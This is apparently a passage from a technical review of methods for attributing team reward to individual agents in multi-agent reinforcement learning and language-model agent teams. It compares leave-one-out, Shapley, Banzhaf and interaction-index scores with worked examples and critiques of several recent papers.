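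In both cases, teams with uneven importance scores performed worse, but this doesn't show that the unevenness caused the weaker performance. If one agent fails to learn for some unrelated reason, its importance falls, the scores become uneven and the team earns less. Parameter sharing can also affect both the scores and the return. A single network that learns from every agent's experience has more data, which can raise the return, and it tends to give all agents the same skills, which evens out their scores.

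The paper's summary figures also don't fully support its claim that algorithms do better with parameter sharing. The following are the average returns over seven foraging tasks, as printed.

| Algorithm | One shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| MAPPO | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| IQL | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| VDN | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| QMIX | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The general claim fits MAA2C, IQL and VDN, but MAPPO and QMIX have higher returns with separate networks. Returns did drop for IQL and VDN, the two algorithms whose scores became most uneven.

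The importance plots behind both diagnoses come from a single training run. Mahjoub and colleagues explain that identical agents can take on different roles in different runs, so averaging the score of "agent 1" over several runs would combine scores from different roles. The same objection applies to the equal-speed predators. But the spread of scores within a team can still be compared across runs, because it doesn't depend on how the agents are numbered. Averaging that spread over the ten runs of each algorithm would have shown whether the pattern was typical.

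In teams with mixed unit types, uneven scores can accompany good performance. In MMM2, the agents' scores settled into distinct groups, sometimes with units of the same type in different groups. MAPPO, whose scores set apart the marines that die early, performed better than MAA2C. With stalkers and zealots, the MAPPO agents' scores also moved apart once the team had reached an optimal solution. In foraging, however, uneven scores accompanied failure, so an engineer who wants to use the scores for diagnosis has to know beforehand how work should be divided in the task.

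The effect of parameter sharing also reversed in MMM2. With a shared network, MAA2C didn't reach a stable policy in any of six runs, while MAPPO did about equally well with or without sharing. With separate networks, MAA2C's scores distinguished the groups of units more clearly and no longer consistently gave a marauder too much weight. Mahjoub and colleagues link this to theoretical work which found that sharing is less effective when agents have different abilities. The scores fit that explanation, although the poor returns were already a sign of a problem.

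### Checking scores without individual rewards

A check that relies on counting catches, apples or deliveries works only in tasks where someone can count them, and those tasks need an attribution method least. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a different check. If a method correctly identifies the most important agent at each moment, disrupting that agent should change the team's reward more than disrupting one chosen at random.

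Their own method, EMAI, trains a second set of agents, called "masking agents". At every time step, each one decides whether to replace one team member's action with a random action. Training rewards them for masking as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its usual level. They therefore learn to avoid masking an agent when its action matters, and EMAI treats a low probability of masking as high importance. Because training takes the rest of the episode into account, this score can reflect delayed effects that Agent Importance misses. The masking agents share a reward, so they have a credit assignment problem of their own, which EMAI handles by combining their values as QMIX does.

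The test randomises the action of the agent rated most important at each step and measures the change in the episode's reward. It divides this by the change when it picks the agent at random, so a ratio of 1 means the ratings are no better than chance. EMAI had the highest ratio on all seven tasks, 11% to 118% above the other methods. The tasks came from StarCraft, simulated football and simple navigation games, and each experiment ran for 500 episodes.

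One rival method used the values that algorithms such as QMIX learn for each agent during training. In the largest task, 27 marines against 30, all three rival methods had ratios close to or below 1. This is direct evidence that a value that helps train a team may not show which agent matters.

The test favours EMAI because EMAI's training objective closely resembles what the test measures. Chen and colleagues left the Shapley value and Agent Importance out of their comparison, so the result doesn't show whether EMAI improves on either. Since the test disrupts only the top-rated agent, it supports the choice of that agent but doesn't validate the size of any agent's score.

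Two practical experiments tested EMAI in ways slightly less closely tied to its training objective. In the first, the researchers added noise to the top-rated agent's observations. In all seven tasks, this reduced the team's reward more when EMAI chose the agent than when the other methods did. In the second, they tried to repair the team by changing the top-rated agent's actions. When that agent was in a situation similar to one from a successful episode, the program substituted the action that had worked there. In a football task, the average reward rose by 1.44 with EMAI's choices and changed by between −0.63 and +0.07 with the other methods' choices. EMAI's average gain was the largest in every task, but in some it was small compared with the variation, such as 0.72 with a standard deviation of 1.11 in one navigation game.

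Thirty-six people also watched replays, and 75% of them found EMAI's choices closest to their intuition, while 58% found them helpful for spotting flaws in a strategy. In the battle with 27 marines, for example, EMAI marked the units on the flanks that spread out to surround the enemy, which a count of hits would not have singled out. Agreement with intuition makes an explanation easier to use, but viewers may share a mistaken idea of what mattered.

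*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures, without using rewards, how one agent's action changes its teammates' policies, in particular whether it makes them more certain about what to do. The score, called the Intended Cooperation Value, averages this effect over different orders in which the agents could act, an idea borrowed from the Shapley value.

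Their introductory example is another case of preparation. Two players must both reach a target to earn a shared reward, and a lock blocks the second player's shorter path. When the first player steps on a key, the lock opens and the second player's policy shifts towards that path. The first player receives credit at once, long before the reward arrives and even if the second player still goes the other way, because the score measures what the action made possible.

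A method based only on policies can thus credit the robot for clearing an aisle, provided its teammate's policy responds to the clear aisle. But an agent can also make its teammate more certain about a bad decision, for example by blocking every route except a poor one. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore also compare the effects on policies with changes in the teams' learned value functions, and report that their score reliably credits behaviour that makes success more likely. That comparison again requires an estimate of the reward, so the score depends on how accurate the critic's estimates are.

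## What should stand in for an agent that is taken out?

An agent's score is the outcome with the agent minus the outcome with a stand-in in its place. The first outcome is observable, but the second depends on the choice of stand-in. Suppose two warehouse robots each bring ten parcels through a one-lane corridor. The table shows robot 2's leave-one-out score for six stand-ins.

| What takes robot 2's place | Parcels delivered | Robot 2's score |
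|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| An idle robot parked out of the way | 10 | 10 |
| An idle robot standing in the corridor | 0 | 20 |
| A robot that moves at random | 6 | 14 |
| A robot with an older version of the same program | 17 | 3 |
| An equally good robot | 20 | 0 |

Robot 2 behaves the same way throughout, and each score is correct for its own comparison. An owner considering selling the robot needs the first row. An engineer worried about a breakdown in the corridor needs the third, and one who wants to know what the last software update achieved needs the fifth.

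The stand-in also changes the situations the teammates face. Their policies are neural networks fitted to situations from training, which may never have included a teammate that freezes, wanders or vanishes. Suppose robot 1 learned to wait until robot 2 leaves the corridor. If robot 2 freezes there, robot 1 waits forever, even if it could easily have learned a detour. Robot 2's score of 20 then partly reflects robot 1's inability to adapt. Using an older version of robot 2's program as the stand-in would keep robot 1 in more familiar situations, but the score would then measure only the difference between the two versions.

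Removing robot 2 entirely avoids the blocked corridor, but it isn't always possible. A network whose input has a slot for each teammate still needs a value in that slot, and an empty slot may be as unlike its training data as a frozen robot. Engineers could retrain the remaining robots, but the score would then apply to a team that never had robot 2.

### Idle, random and borrowed actions in Harvest

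Heuillet and colleagues compared three stand-ins in Harvest, the apple-picking game: no action, a random action, and the action of a randomly chosen teammate. Scores with no action differed from scores with a teammate's action by 73.1 reward units on average. Scores with a random action and with a teammate's action differed by 20.5 units. These gaps are large for a team that earned about 450 units in total.

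The paper prefers "no action" as the most faithful method because randomly moving agents disturb the game. In Harvest they can strip a tree so that no more apples grow, and in the predator game they lose points at the borders. According to the paper, these losses lower the global reward in most coalitions and therefore the Shapley values.

The last step doesn't follow, because Shapley values add up to v(full team) − v(empty coalition) by the efficiency property, and the stand-in affects only the second term. If a team of stand-ins does worse, the total of the scores rises. Suppose two trained agents earn 10 points together. With idle stand-ins, a team with one trained agent earns 5 and a team with none earns 0, so each agent's Shapley value is 5. With stand-ins that strip the trees, a team with one trained agent earns 0 and a team with none loses 4. The first trained agent added then contributes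 4 and the second contributes 10, so each agent's Shapley value is the average, 7.

The published gaps suggest that something else happened in Harvest. The random-action scores must have differed from the no-action scores by at least 73.1 − 20.5 = 52.6 units on average. If the random-action scores were all lower, as the paper's account implies, the two totals for the default team of six differ by more than 300 units. If the scores are true Shapley values, six randomly moving agents would then earn over 300 units more than six idle ones. That is possible, because an agent that wanders across a map full of apples may pick many of them. The sampled scores may also not be true Shapley values, since the paper doesn't state how likely each coalition was to be sampled. A few episodes with six random agents would have helped settle the question.

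"No action" may still be a sensible choice in Harvest, where an idle agent neither picks apples nor strips trees. The scores then measure what the agents add to an untouched orchard. In a game with narrow corridors, the same stand-in could be the most disruptive of the three. The borrowed action comes from a teammate in the coalition, so the method doesn't define what happens when the coalition is empty.

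### A baseline policy inside a learned model: MACIE

In MACIE, the user chooses the stand-in. Weinberg suggests a random policy, no action, or an earlier, weaker version of the agent's policy.

The tool uses recorded episodes to learn a structural causal model, rather than rerunning the real environment. The model is a diagram of which variables affect which others, with an equation for each variable. To score an agent, the tool draws a sequence of baseline actions for a whole episode and uses the model to predict how the environment and the other agents would respond. It repeats this with new sequences, ideally 10 to 100 times, and subtracts the average predicted outcome from the real one. Unlike Wolpert and Tumer's clamping, this allows the teammates to react.

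The predictions are only as accurate as the model, and the recordings show the trained agents' normal behaviour. Unless an agent sometimes stood still or moved at random, the equations have to extrapolate to episodes unlike any recorded. COMA's critic has the same weakness with rarely tried actions. An earlier version of the policy is probably a safer baseline here, because it stays closer to the recorded behaviour.

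Weinberg reports an average absolute score of 5.07 with a standard deviation below 0.05, and an average computing time of 0.79 seconds per dataset. The small spread suggests that the calculation is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the model predicted the right outcome. Checking that would require real episodes in which an agent followed the baseline.

The stand-in also affects MACIE's synergy index, which is meant to detect teams that achieve more together than their members do separately. The index subtracts the sum of all one-agent coalitions' outcomes from the full team's outcome, then divides by the larger of those two amounts. Suppose three robots earn 4 points each without affecting one another. With idle stand-ins, the one-robot coalitions earn 4 points each, or 12 in total, and the index is 0, as it should be. If each stand-in earns 2 points, a one-robot coalition earns 4 + 2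 + 2 = 8. The three coalitions then total 24, and the index is (12 − 24)/24 = −0.5, although the robots still don't affect one another. The highest value that Weinberg reports, 0.461, therefore has no clear meaning unless the baseline is known.

MACIE's score for pairs of agents has its labels reversed. The score is the loss when the baseline replaces both agents, minus the two agents' individual scores. If two robots earn 12 together and nothing apart, the score is 12 − 12 − 12 = −12, which Weinberg labels interference or redundancy. If either robot could earn the 12 alone, the score is 12 − 0 − 0 = 12, and the label is cooperation.

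### A learned mask: EMAI

EMAI, the method of Chen and colleagues, replaces an agent's action with a random one. Its masking agents learn which actions they can randomise while keeping the reward near its usual level, and an agent they seldom mask counts as important.

The masking agents work as a team, so one agent's score depends on which others act at random. In the running example, robot A needs either B or C to earn 12 points. If random actions never help, the masking agents can randomise B or C without loss, but not both. They might always mask B, or always mask C. Chance in training would then determine which of the two interchangeable robots appears important and which appears unimportant.

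EMAI's objective also treats a rise in reward the same as a fall. Suppose an agent plays so badly that random actions would improve the team's result. Masking it would raise the reward above its usual level, so the masking agents learn not to mask it, and EMAI rates it as important. This kind of importance score therefore doesn't show whether an agent helps or harms the team.

EMAI's good results in the fidelity test don't rule out this problem, because the test also measures only the size of the change. The test uses the same stand-in as the training, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would be the same if the agents stood still instead.

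EMAI's ratings also apply to at least one disturbance that it didn't train on, which is noise in an agent's observations. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the observations of the agents each method chose, the reward fell by 14% to 289% more with EMAI's choices than with the other methods' choices. In the battle with eight marines, it fell by 1.43 with EMAI's choices and by 0.41 to 0.53 with the others.

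### No stand-in: Intended Cooperation Values

Selmonaj and colleagues don't need a stand-in because they leave every agent in the game. Their method, Intended Cooperation Values, compares the teammates' policies just before and just after an agent's action takes effect.

Agents normally act at the same time, so the program first has to separate their effects. It carries out the actions of each step one at a time, in a random order. After each action, it looks at the teammates whose actions are still to come and calculates how certain they would now be about what to do:

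certainty = log(number of possible actions) − entropy of the policy.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the actions. If a teammate has four possible moves and would choose either of two with equal probability, its entropy is 1 bit and its certainty is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the agent's action opens a door and the teammate would now always go through it, the entropy drops to 0 and the certainty rises to 2 bits. The agent receives the increase in certainty, 1 bit. A second version of the score measures how closely two agents' policies agree by comparing their action probabilities for the same observation.

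The result measures an agent's influence on its teammates' decisions, not its share of the team's return. Warehouse robots that work in separate aisles would all score about 0, whether they bring many parcels or sit idle, because none of them affects what the others do.

Greater certainty often accompanied a higher expected return, but the relation varied between games. In a foraging game where all the agents had to surround an apple and load it together, when one agent moved to the square below the apple, its teammates became more certain where to go and the critics' estimates of their returns rose. In a game of tag, the prey became more certain as predators approached, presumably because it had to flee, but its estimated return fell. In simulated football, the scores didn't strictly match the changes in value either. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore recommend using knowledge of the task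 to interpret the scores.

The method keeps every agent on the team, but it still relies on states that may never occur. If a game moves all its agents at once, the program has to reconstruct the intermediate states from a recording by updating one agent at a time. One agent may then have entered a square that another hasn't yet left. A policy's reaction to such a state may be weak evidence about the real game.

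### Four interventions on teams of language models

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, tested how much the choice of stand-in matters in teams of language models. They define an attribution query by three choices: a metric such as the share of tasks solved, a set of coalition weights, and an intervention that specifies what happens to an agent. The score of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ_S w(S)·[ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)].

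Here S is the set of agents that the experimenters have changed, whereas a coalition in the earlier formulas was the set of agents still working normally. ν(S) is the team's average result after those changes, and w(S) is the weight. A positive score therefore means that changing the agent helps. Under removal, an indispensable agent has a large negative score, where the earlier formulas would give it a positive one. In the running example, robot A's leave-one-out score is 0 − 12 = −12.

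Lu and colleagues compared four interventions:

- **Ablation** removes the agent and runs the smaller team.
- **Introspective removal** asks a language model to judge how the team would have done without the agent, and runs nothing.
- **Model replacement** keeps the agent's role, instructions and tools but swaps its language model. The main experiments replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-120B.
- **Prompt optimization** keeps the model and rewrites the agent's instructions with an automatic optimizer.

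They applied these to four team structures. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and the system returns the first successful attempt. In a decentralized team, all agents share their findings between rounds. A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, advises the workers and writes the final answer. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its workers can communicate directly with each other.

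The teams worked on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting items in a version of Minecraft), WorkBench (office tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Each team had only four or five workers and at most one orchestrator, so Lu and colleagues could run every coalition and calculate full Shapley values. They calculated the scores on 100 tasks per benchmark, tested decisions based on those scores on 200 others, and ran each setup three times.

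### When the credit goes to the orchestrator

Under ablation, the orchestrator had the most negative Shapley value in every team that had one, from −0.16 to −0.34. Removing it lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, averaged over coalitions with the Shapley weights. Replacing its language model generally had little effect, with Shapley values between −0.04 and +0.03. These teams needed an agent to hand out tasks and write the answer, but another model could do it about as well.

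The difference also appears in how evenly the scores are spread across the team. Lu and colleagues measure this on a scale from 0, where one agent has all the credit or blame, to 1, where all the scores are equally large. The table gives the values for teams with an orchestrator.

| Benchmark | Centralized, ablation | Centralized, replacement | Hybrid, ablation | Hybrid, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
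| PlanCraft | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| WorkBench | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Ablation concentrated the Shapley values more than replacement did in all eight comparisons. With leave-one-out scores, replacement produced more concentration in two of the eight. In centralized PlanCraft teams, for example, the concentration was 0.53 for ablation and 0.39 for replacement. This measure is unreliable when all the scores are small, because chance variation in one of them can look like concentration. Replacement scores had a median size of only 0.012, so the orchestrators' own scores are the stronger evidence.

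The programming team shows how an agent's measured effect can depend on the intervention. Only the Coder could edit the solution, so removing it hurt the team badly, with scores of −0.62 and −0.64 in the independent and decentralized teams. Replacing the Coder's model also reduced success in all four structures. The Coder was the team's most important worker, but its instructions had little room for improvement, and better ones added only 0.02 to 0.03.

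The choice of stand-in matters when the scores are used to decide which agent to change. An earlier method, CG-OPO, used Shapley values under ablation to choose which agent's instructions to improve. When Lu and colleagues improved one agent per team, success averaged 44.2% with CG-OPO's choice, 48.0% with leave-one-out scores computed for prompt optimization rather than ablation, and 49.1% with the corresponding Shapley values. The gap was widest on WorkBench, where choosing by scores for prompt optimization raised success by 11 points and CG-OPO's choice raised it by 4. These results come from tasks not used in the scoring, so they are good evidence that the stand-in should match the planned change.

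The results of model replacement depend on the substitute. When Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes with 3 to 32 billion parameters in PlanCraft teams, the agents' rankings varied, particularly among the less important agents. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it resembled ablation.

### Can a language model predict what removal would do?

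Introspective removal is appealing because it doesn't require running the smaller teams. Lu and colleagues checked it by comparing the judges' estimates with the measured success of every coalition, using rank correlation and R². Rank correlation measures how well a judge orders the coalitions, while R² measures how closely its estimates match the measured values. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

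On PlanCraft, the judges were wrong in 30% to 52% of individual cases, mostly because they predicted success where the real team failed. In centralized teams, R² ranged from −12 to −39, depending on the judge. A more capable model didn't help, as GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than the smaller GPT-5-mini did. Lu and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5-mini a detailed rubric, having it revise its answers, and taking a majority vote of three judgments, but none of these changes helped consistently.

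The judges were better at ranking the coalitions. In the same centralized teams, their rank correlations with the real results were 0.67 to 0.80, while two separate rounds of real ablation on PlanCraft agreed with each other only at 0.76 to 0.86. In independent teams on LiveCodeBench, the judges also got the levels nearly right, because it is easy to predict that a team without its Coder will fail. But in independent teams on BrowseComp-Plus, the rank correlations were below −0.7, so the judges put the coalitions in nearly the reverse order. Someone who relies on a judge can't tell which case applies without running some real ablations.

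### Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings

Lu and colleagues also varied the coalition weights. The average rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values was 0.82 for ablation, 0.70 for introspective removal and 0.77 for prompt optimization. For model replacement, the paper gives figures between 0.62 and 0.66 in different places.

Part of this agreement comes from obviously essential agents, such as the Coder or an orchestrator, which both methods rank the same. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in every coalition and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.113 on average. Agreement was weakest on WorkBench, where the correlation under ablation was 0.50 in independent teams and 0.10 in decentralized ones. Two agents in WorkBench had identical roles and, as with robots B and C, leave-one-out gave the duplicates little weight while the Shapley value gave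 them more.

The disagreements between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings had little effect on decisions. Lu and colleagues changed the agents one after another in the order of each ranking and averaged the success rate over all the stages. The average was only 0.004 lower for leave-one-out rankings than for Shapley rankings, compared with a typical average of 0.38. This comparison is lenient because all rankings share the same first stage, with no agent changed, and the same last stage, with every agent changed. But the two methods also chose the same top agent in 39 of 47 settings with other language models in the teams. Leave-one-out scores usually seem to be enough for choosing a single agent to change.

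### A medical team with two kinds of credit

The metric, the third part of the query, can matter as much as the stand-in. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical team in which one agent assigns the case, specialists discuss it, a lead physician summarises the discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and safety. All the agents used GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 (27B) in one role at a time, then measured the team's accuracy on medical exam questions and its score on medical ethics questions.

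Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8, so GPT-5-mini was the better choice for that role on both metrics. Replacing the specialists' model also lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 6 points, the largest gain of any role. Lu and colleagues describe the two rankings as almost completely reversed. When they then replaced the model for the specialists, the agent that assigns cases and the reviewer of the reasoning all at once, the ethics score rose by 4 points and accuracy stayed the same.

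The accuracy ranking rests on little evidence, because there were only 100 exam questions and a single answer changes the score by 1 point. Lu and colleagues tested their choices for the four benchmarks on fresh tasks, but they describe no separate ethics questions for the medical team. Part of the 4-point gain may therefore come from choosing roles that happened to do well on these questions.

When Lu and colleagues removed three agents outright, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points, so the scores also don't show that the specialists' role made the team less ethical. The gain from replacement seems to have come from Qwen answering ethics questions better in those roles, so it reflects a difference between two models.

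## When do the splits mislead because agents depend on one another?

Suppose two robots earn 10 points together. The table shows three ways this could happen, with the leave-one-out scores and Shapley values for each.

| Job | Robot 1 alone | Robot 2 alone | Both | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beam that needs both robots | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
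| A task that either robot can do alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Separate parcels for each robot | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three jobs, so an owner can't use them to work out whether the team would lose all, half or none of its 10 points without one of the robots. The leave-one-out scores give the correct loss in each job. But they add up to 20 for the beam and to 0 for the task that either robot can do, so they don't divide the 10 points for those two jobs.

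### Removing two agents at once

In the running example, A has the only lifting arm, and the team earns 12 points if A works with B or C. The leave-one-out scores are 12 for A and 0 each for B and C. An engineer who removed both B and C because they scored zero would lose all 12 points. The scores would be the same if A could earn the 12 points alone, but then removing B and C would not change the team's total.

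Shapley values do distinguish these teams, with 8, 2 and 2 for the first and 12, 0 and 0 for the second. But they don't predict how much a team's score falls when agents are removed. In the first team, B and C have Shapley values of 2 each, yet removing B alone leaves the score unchanged and removing both lowers it by 12 points.

The engineer can avoid the mistake by recalculating the leave-one-out scores after each removal. Once B is gone, C's score rises from 0 to 12. Lu and colleagues instead ranked the agents in their language-model teams once and removed them in that order. On the office tasks of WorkBench, removing the first agent raised the success rate by 3.5 points, but further removals lowered it. The WorkBench teams contained two agents with identical roles, so losing a backup may partly explain the decline, although the paper doesn't test this.

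The Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf introduced in a 1965 article on weighted voting, gives a third set of scores. It averages an agent's marginal contributions with equal weight over all coalitions of the others. A adds 0 to the empty coalition and 12 to each of the other three, so its index is 36/4 = 9. B adds 12 to A alone and nothing to the other three, so its index is 3, and C's is also 3. These add up to 15, so the Banzhaf index isn't efficient either. It is still useful in practice, because it gives the average number of points a robot adds if each of the others independently breaks down half the time, which is 9 for A.

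### Harsanyi dividends

The three parts that make up the coalition values in the running example (12 points for A with B, 12 for A with C, and −12 for all three) are Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a coalition is what remains of its value after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

d(T) = v(T) − Σ d(R), summed over all R inside T other than T itself.

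For the full team, this is 12 − 12 − 12 = −12.

Each of the three scores is the sum of an agent's shares of the dividends, and the scores differ only in the size of those shares. The table shows how much of a dividend each coalition member receives.

| Score | Dividend of one agent | Dividend of a pair | Dividend of three agents | Robot A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | all | all | all | 12 + 12 − 12 = 12 |
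| Shapley value | all | 1/2 | 1/3 | 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 |
| Banzhaf index | all | 1/2 | 1/4 | 6 + 6 − 3 = 9 |

Leave-one-out assigns the whole dividend to every member, because removing any one of them destroys it. The Shapley value divides it equally. When agents join in a random order, the dividend appears once the last member of the coalition arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proves this equal split algebraically. Under the Banzhaf index, an agent in a group of three receives the dividend only if both of the others are present, which has probability 1/4.

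Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, study how the inputs of a machine-learning model contribute to its output, but the mathematics also applies to agents. They show that each method in a family of attribution methods amounts to a policy for distributing "synergies", the effects that a group of inputs has only jointly. Different lists of reasonable requirements lead to different policies, so they conclude that users have to choose a method based on their purpose.

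In the running example, the −12 exists because B and C do the same job, yet the Shapley value assigns a third of it to A. Dividing the −12 between B and C alone would give A all 12 points and the other two nothing. The dividends alone give no reason to prefer either split.

### When the scores agree

Subtracting the shares in the table gives the difference between an agent's leave-one-out score and its Shapley value:

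leave-one-outᵢ − φᵢ = Σ (1 − 1/|T|)·d(T), summed over all coalitions T that contain i.

This sum multiplies what an agent earns alone by 0. The two scores therefore agree for every agent if all dividends of coalitions of two or more agents are zero, which means the team's outcome is the sum of what its members would earn separately. The scores can also agree by coincidence, when positive and negative dividends cancel.

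This formula helps to judge how far the near-perfect correlations between Agent Importance and the Shapley value apply to other tasks. In the simulated warehouse, a robot delivers its shelf alone, so the reward at each step is close to additive and the two scores should agree. In the foraging game, some items need two agents. If such an item is worth 1 point, each of the two agents has a leave-one-out score of 1 and a Shapley value of ½. A correlation ignores a constant factor, so it could be perfect in a task where every item needs two agents, even though leave-one-out counts every point twice. If two agents collect an item that either could have collected alone, each has a leave-one-out score of 0 but still has a Shapley value of ½. In a task with both kinds of item, no constant factor relates the two scores, so the correlation should fall.

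Whether leave-one-out scores and Shapley values agree also depends on how long an agent is inactive. Agent Importance makes an agent idle for a single step, which is too short for a teammate to take over its delivery. Suppose two robots share a warehouse with one parcel, and the nearer robot delivers it. At the delivery step, that robot receives the full point under both scores. If it were missing for the whole episode, the other robot would deliver the parcel instead, so for whole policies each robot's leave-one-out score is 0 and its Shapley value is ½. High correlations at single steps therefore don't show that the two scores agree about trained policies.

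Rankings can completely hide how agents depend on one another. In the running example, leave-one-out and Shapley both rank A first, with B and C tied for second. Neither ranking shows that the team would earn nothing if B and C were both removed.

### How far the scores differ in practice

*Semantic Cooperative Games* measured how much Shapley values and leave-one-out scores disagree in teams of three language-model agents. The teams answered 50 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades each answer against a list of weighted criteria. The agents worked on separate parts of a question without seeing each other's output, and a program combined their answers. The researchers graded the combined answer of every coalition and calculated exact Shapley values. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.575, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With four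 agents it was 0.443.

In one case, the Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0, and the leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0. These numbers fit a simple case of redundancy, although the paper presents the case as a failure that occurs "even without redundancy". If the first agent's answer earns 6 points alone, the second agent's earns 14 alone, and the two together still earn 14, then the second answer covers everything in the first. The Shapley value divides the 6 shared points equally between the two agents, while leave-one-out gives them to neither.

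Lu and colleagues found a higher average correlation, 0.82, when they removed agents, partly because both scores rank an essential agent first. In their WorkBench teams with a duplicated role and no orchestrator, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.50. Agreement therefore depended heavily on how the team was built, as one would expect from the dividends.

Both studies used language models in teams of three to six. There is less evidence for tightly coupled teams in reinforcement learning. In the closest result, Mahjoub and colleagues found that the two scores disagreed most often about a pair of identical stalkers in a StarCraft battle. This fits the same pattern but comes from only one battle.

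### Adding a score for each pair

One remedy is to publish a score for each pair of agents alongside the individual scores. The Shapley interaction index compares what two agents add together with what each adds separately, and averages the difference over coalitions of the others:

I(i, j) = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)].

The sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j, so with only two robots, S can only be the empty coalition. The index distinguishes the three jobs, which the Shapley values could not do. It is 10 − 0 − 0 = +10 for the beam, 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 for the task that either robot can do, and 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 for the separate parcels.

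In the running example, each pair has two coalitions to average over, with and without the third robot.

| Pair | Without the third robot | With the third robot | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 12 | 12 − 12 − 0 + 0 = 0 | +6 |
| A and C | 12 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 12 | 12 − 12 − 0 + 0 = 0 | +6 |
| B and C | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 12 − 12 − 12 + 0 = −12 | −6 |

The −6 gives an engineer a reason, missing from the two leave-one-out scores of 0, to test the removal of B and C together before carrying it out.

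The averaging can also hide dependence. Suppose three robots earn 12 points if at least two of them take part, and nothing otherwise. Without C, robots A and B need each other, so their interaction is +12. With C present, either of them is enough, so their interaction is −12. The index averages these to 0, and the same holds for every pair. Every robot's Shapley value is 4. Three robots that each earn 4 points separately have the same scores. Some teams must look alike, because a team of three has seven values for its nonempty coalitions but only six individual and pairwise scores. Leave-one-out scores would distinguish these two teams, because they are 0 in the first and 4 in the second.

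The size of an interaction also depends on the formula. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn discuss an alternative called the Shapley–Taylor index, whose scores for single agents and pairs must add up to the whole outcome. In the running example, each robot scores 0 on its own, while the pairs score +8 for A and B, +8 for A and C, and −4 for B and C, for a total of 12. These pair scores have the same signs as those from the Shapley interaction index but different sizes.

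*Det-MASO* (Wu and Yang, 2026) applies the Shapley interaction index to a trained team of five agents. Each agent is a neural network that rates stocks and specialises in one type of market. A scheduler network combines the ratings using weights that depend on current market conditions. The value of a coalition is the average rank correlation between its combined ratings and the stocks' returns over the following 20 trading days. To leave an agent out, Wu and Yang drop its ratings and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, without retraining the other agents. With five agents, they could evaluate all 32 coalitions.

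The strongest interaction was positive, between the agent for calm rising markets and the agent for crashes. Wu and Yang take this as support for their training method, which penalises agents for producing similar ratings. They publish only the sign of this interaction and no values for other pairs, so a reader can't judge how strong it is or whether any agents duplicate each other. They also trained a team without the penalty, in which the agents' ratings had an average absolute correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.49 with the penalty. Interaction scores for that team would have shown whether the penalty produced the effect.

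The interaction index in this game can also be negative for two agents whose ratings are unrelated. If each agent's ratings have a correlation of 0.05 with later returns, an equal mixture reaches about 0.07, because averaging cancels some of the noise. The index is then 0.07 − 0.05 − 0.05 = −0.03. A negative value therefore doesn't prove redundancy, and a positive one is more impressive than its size suggests.

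### Groups and communication links

Two older extensions of the Shapley value take the team's structure into account when scoring individuals. Guillermo Owen proposed one in 1977 for players in fixed groups. The agents still join in random order, but members of a group must join one after another. If B and C form a group, the orders B-A-C and C-A-B are excluded. A completes a working team in two of the remaining four orders, so the Owen values are 6 for A, 3 for B and 3 for C.

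The group of B and C now receives 6 points, the same as A, because the job needs A and at least one member of the group. Owen values also avoid an odd effect that duplicates have on Shapley values. If the team consisted only of A and B, each would receive 6. Adding C as a second copy of B raises A's Shapley value to 8 and lowers the combined share of the steadying robots to 4, although the team earns no more. With Owen values, the copies divide B's original 6 points between them.

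The drawback is that someone has to choose the groups. If the designer puts A and B together and leaves C separate, the Owen values become 9, 3 and 0. B and C have the same abilities, so C gets nothing only because of the grouping.

Roger Myerson's value, also from 1977, restricts cooperation to agents that can communicate. If a coalition splits into parts with no link between them, it earns only the sum of what the parts earn separately. In the running example, suppose B can communicate with both A and C, but A and C have no direct link. A and C can then no longer earn the 12 points without B. The Myerson values are 6, 6 and 0, because only B can now help A without going through another robot. If A instead has direct links to both B and C, the values are 8, 2 and 2 as before.

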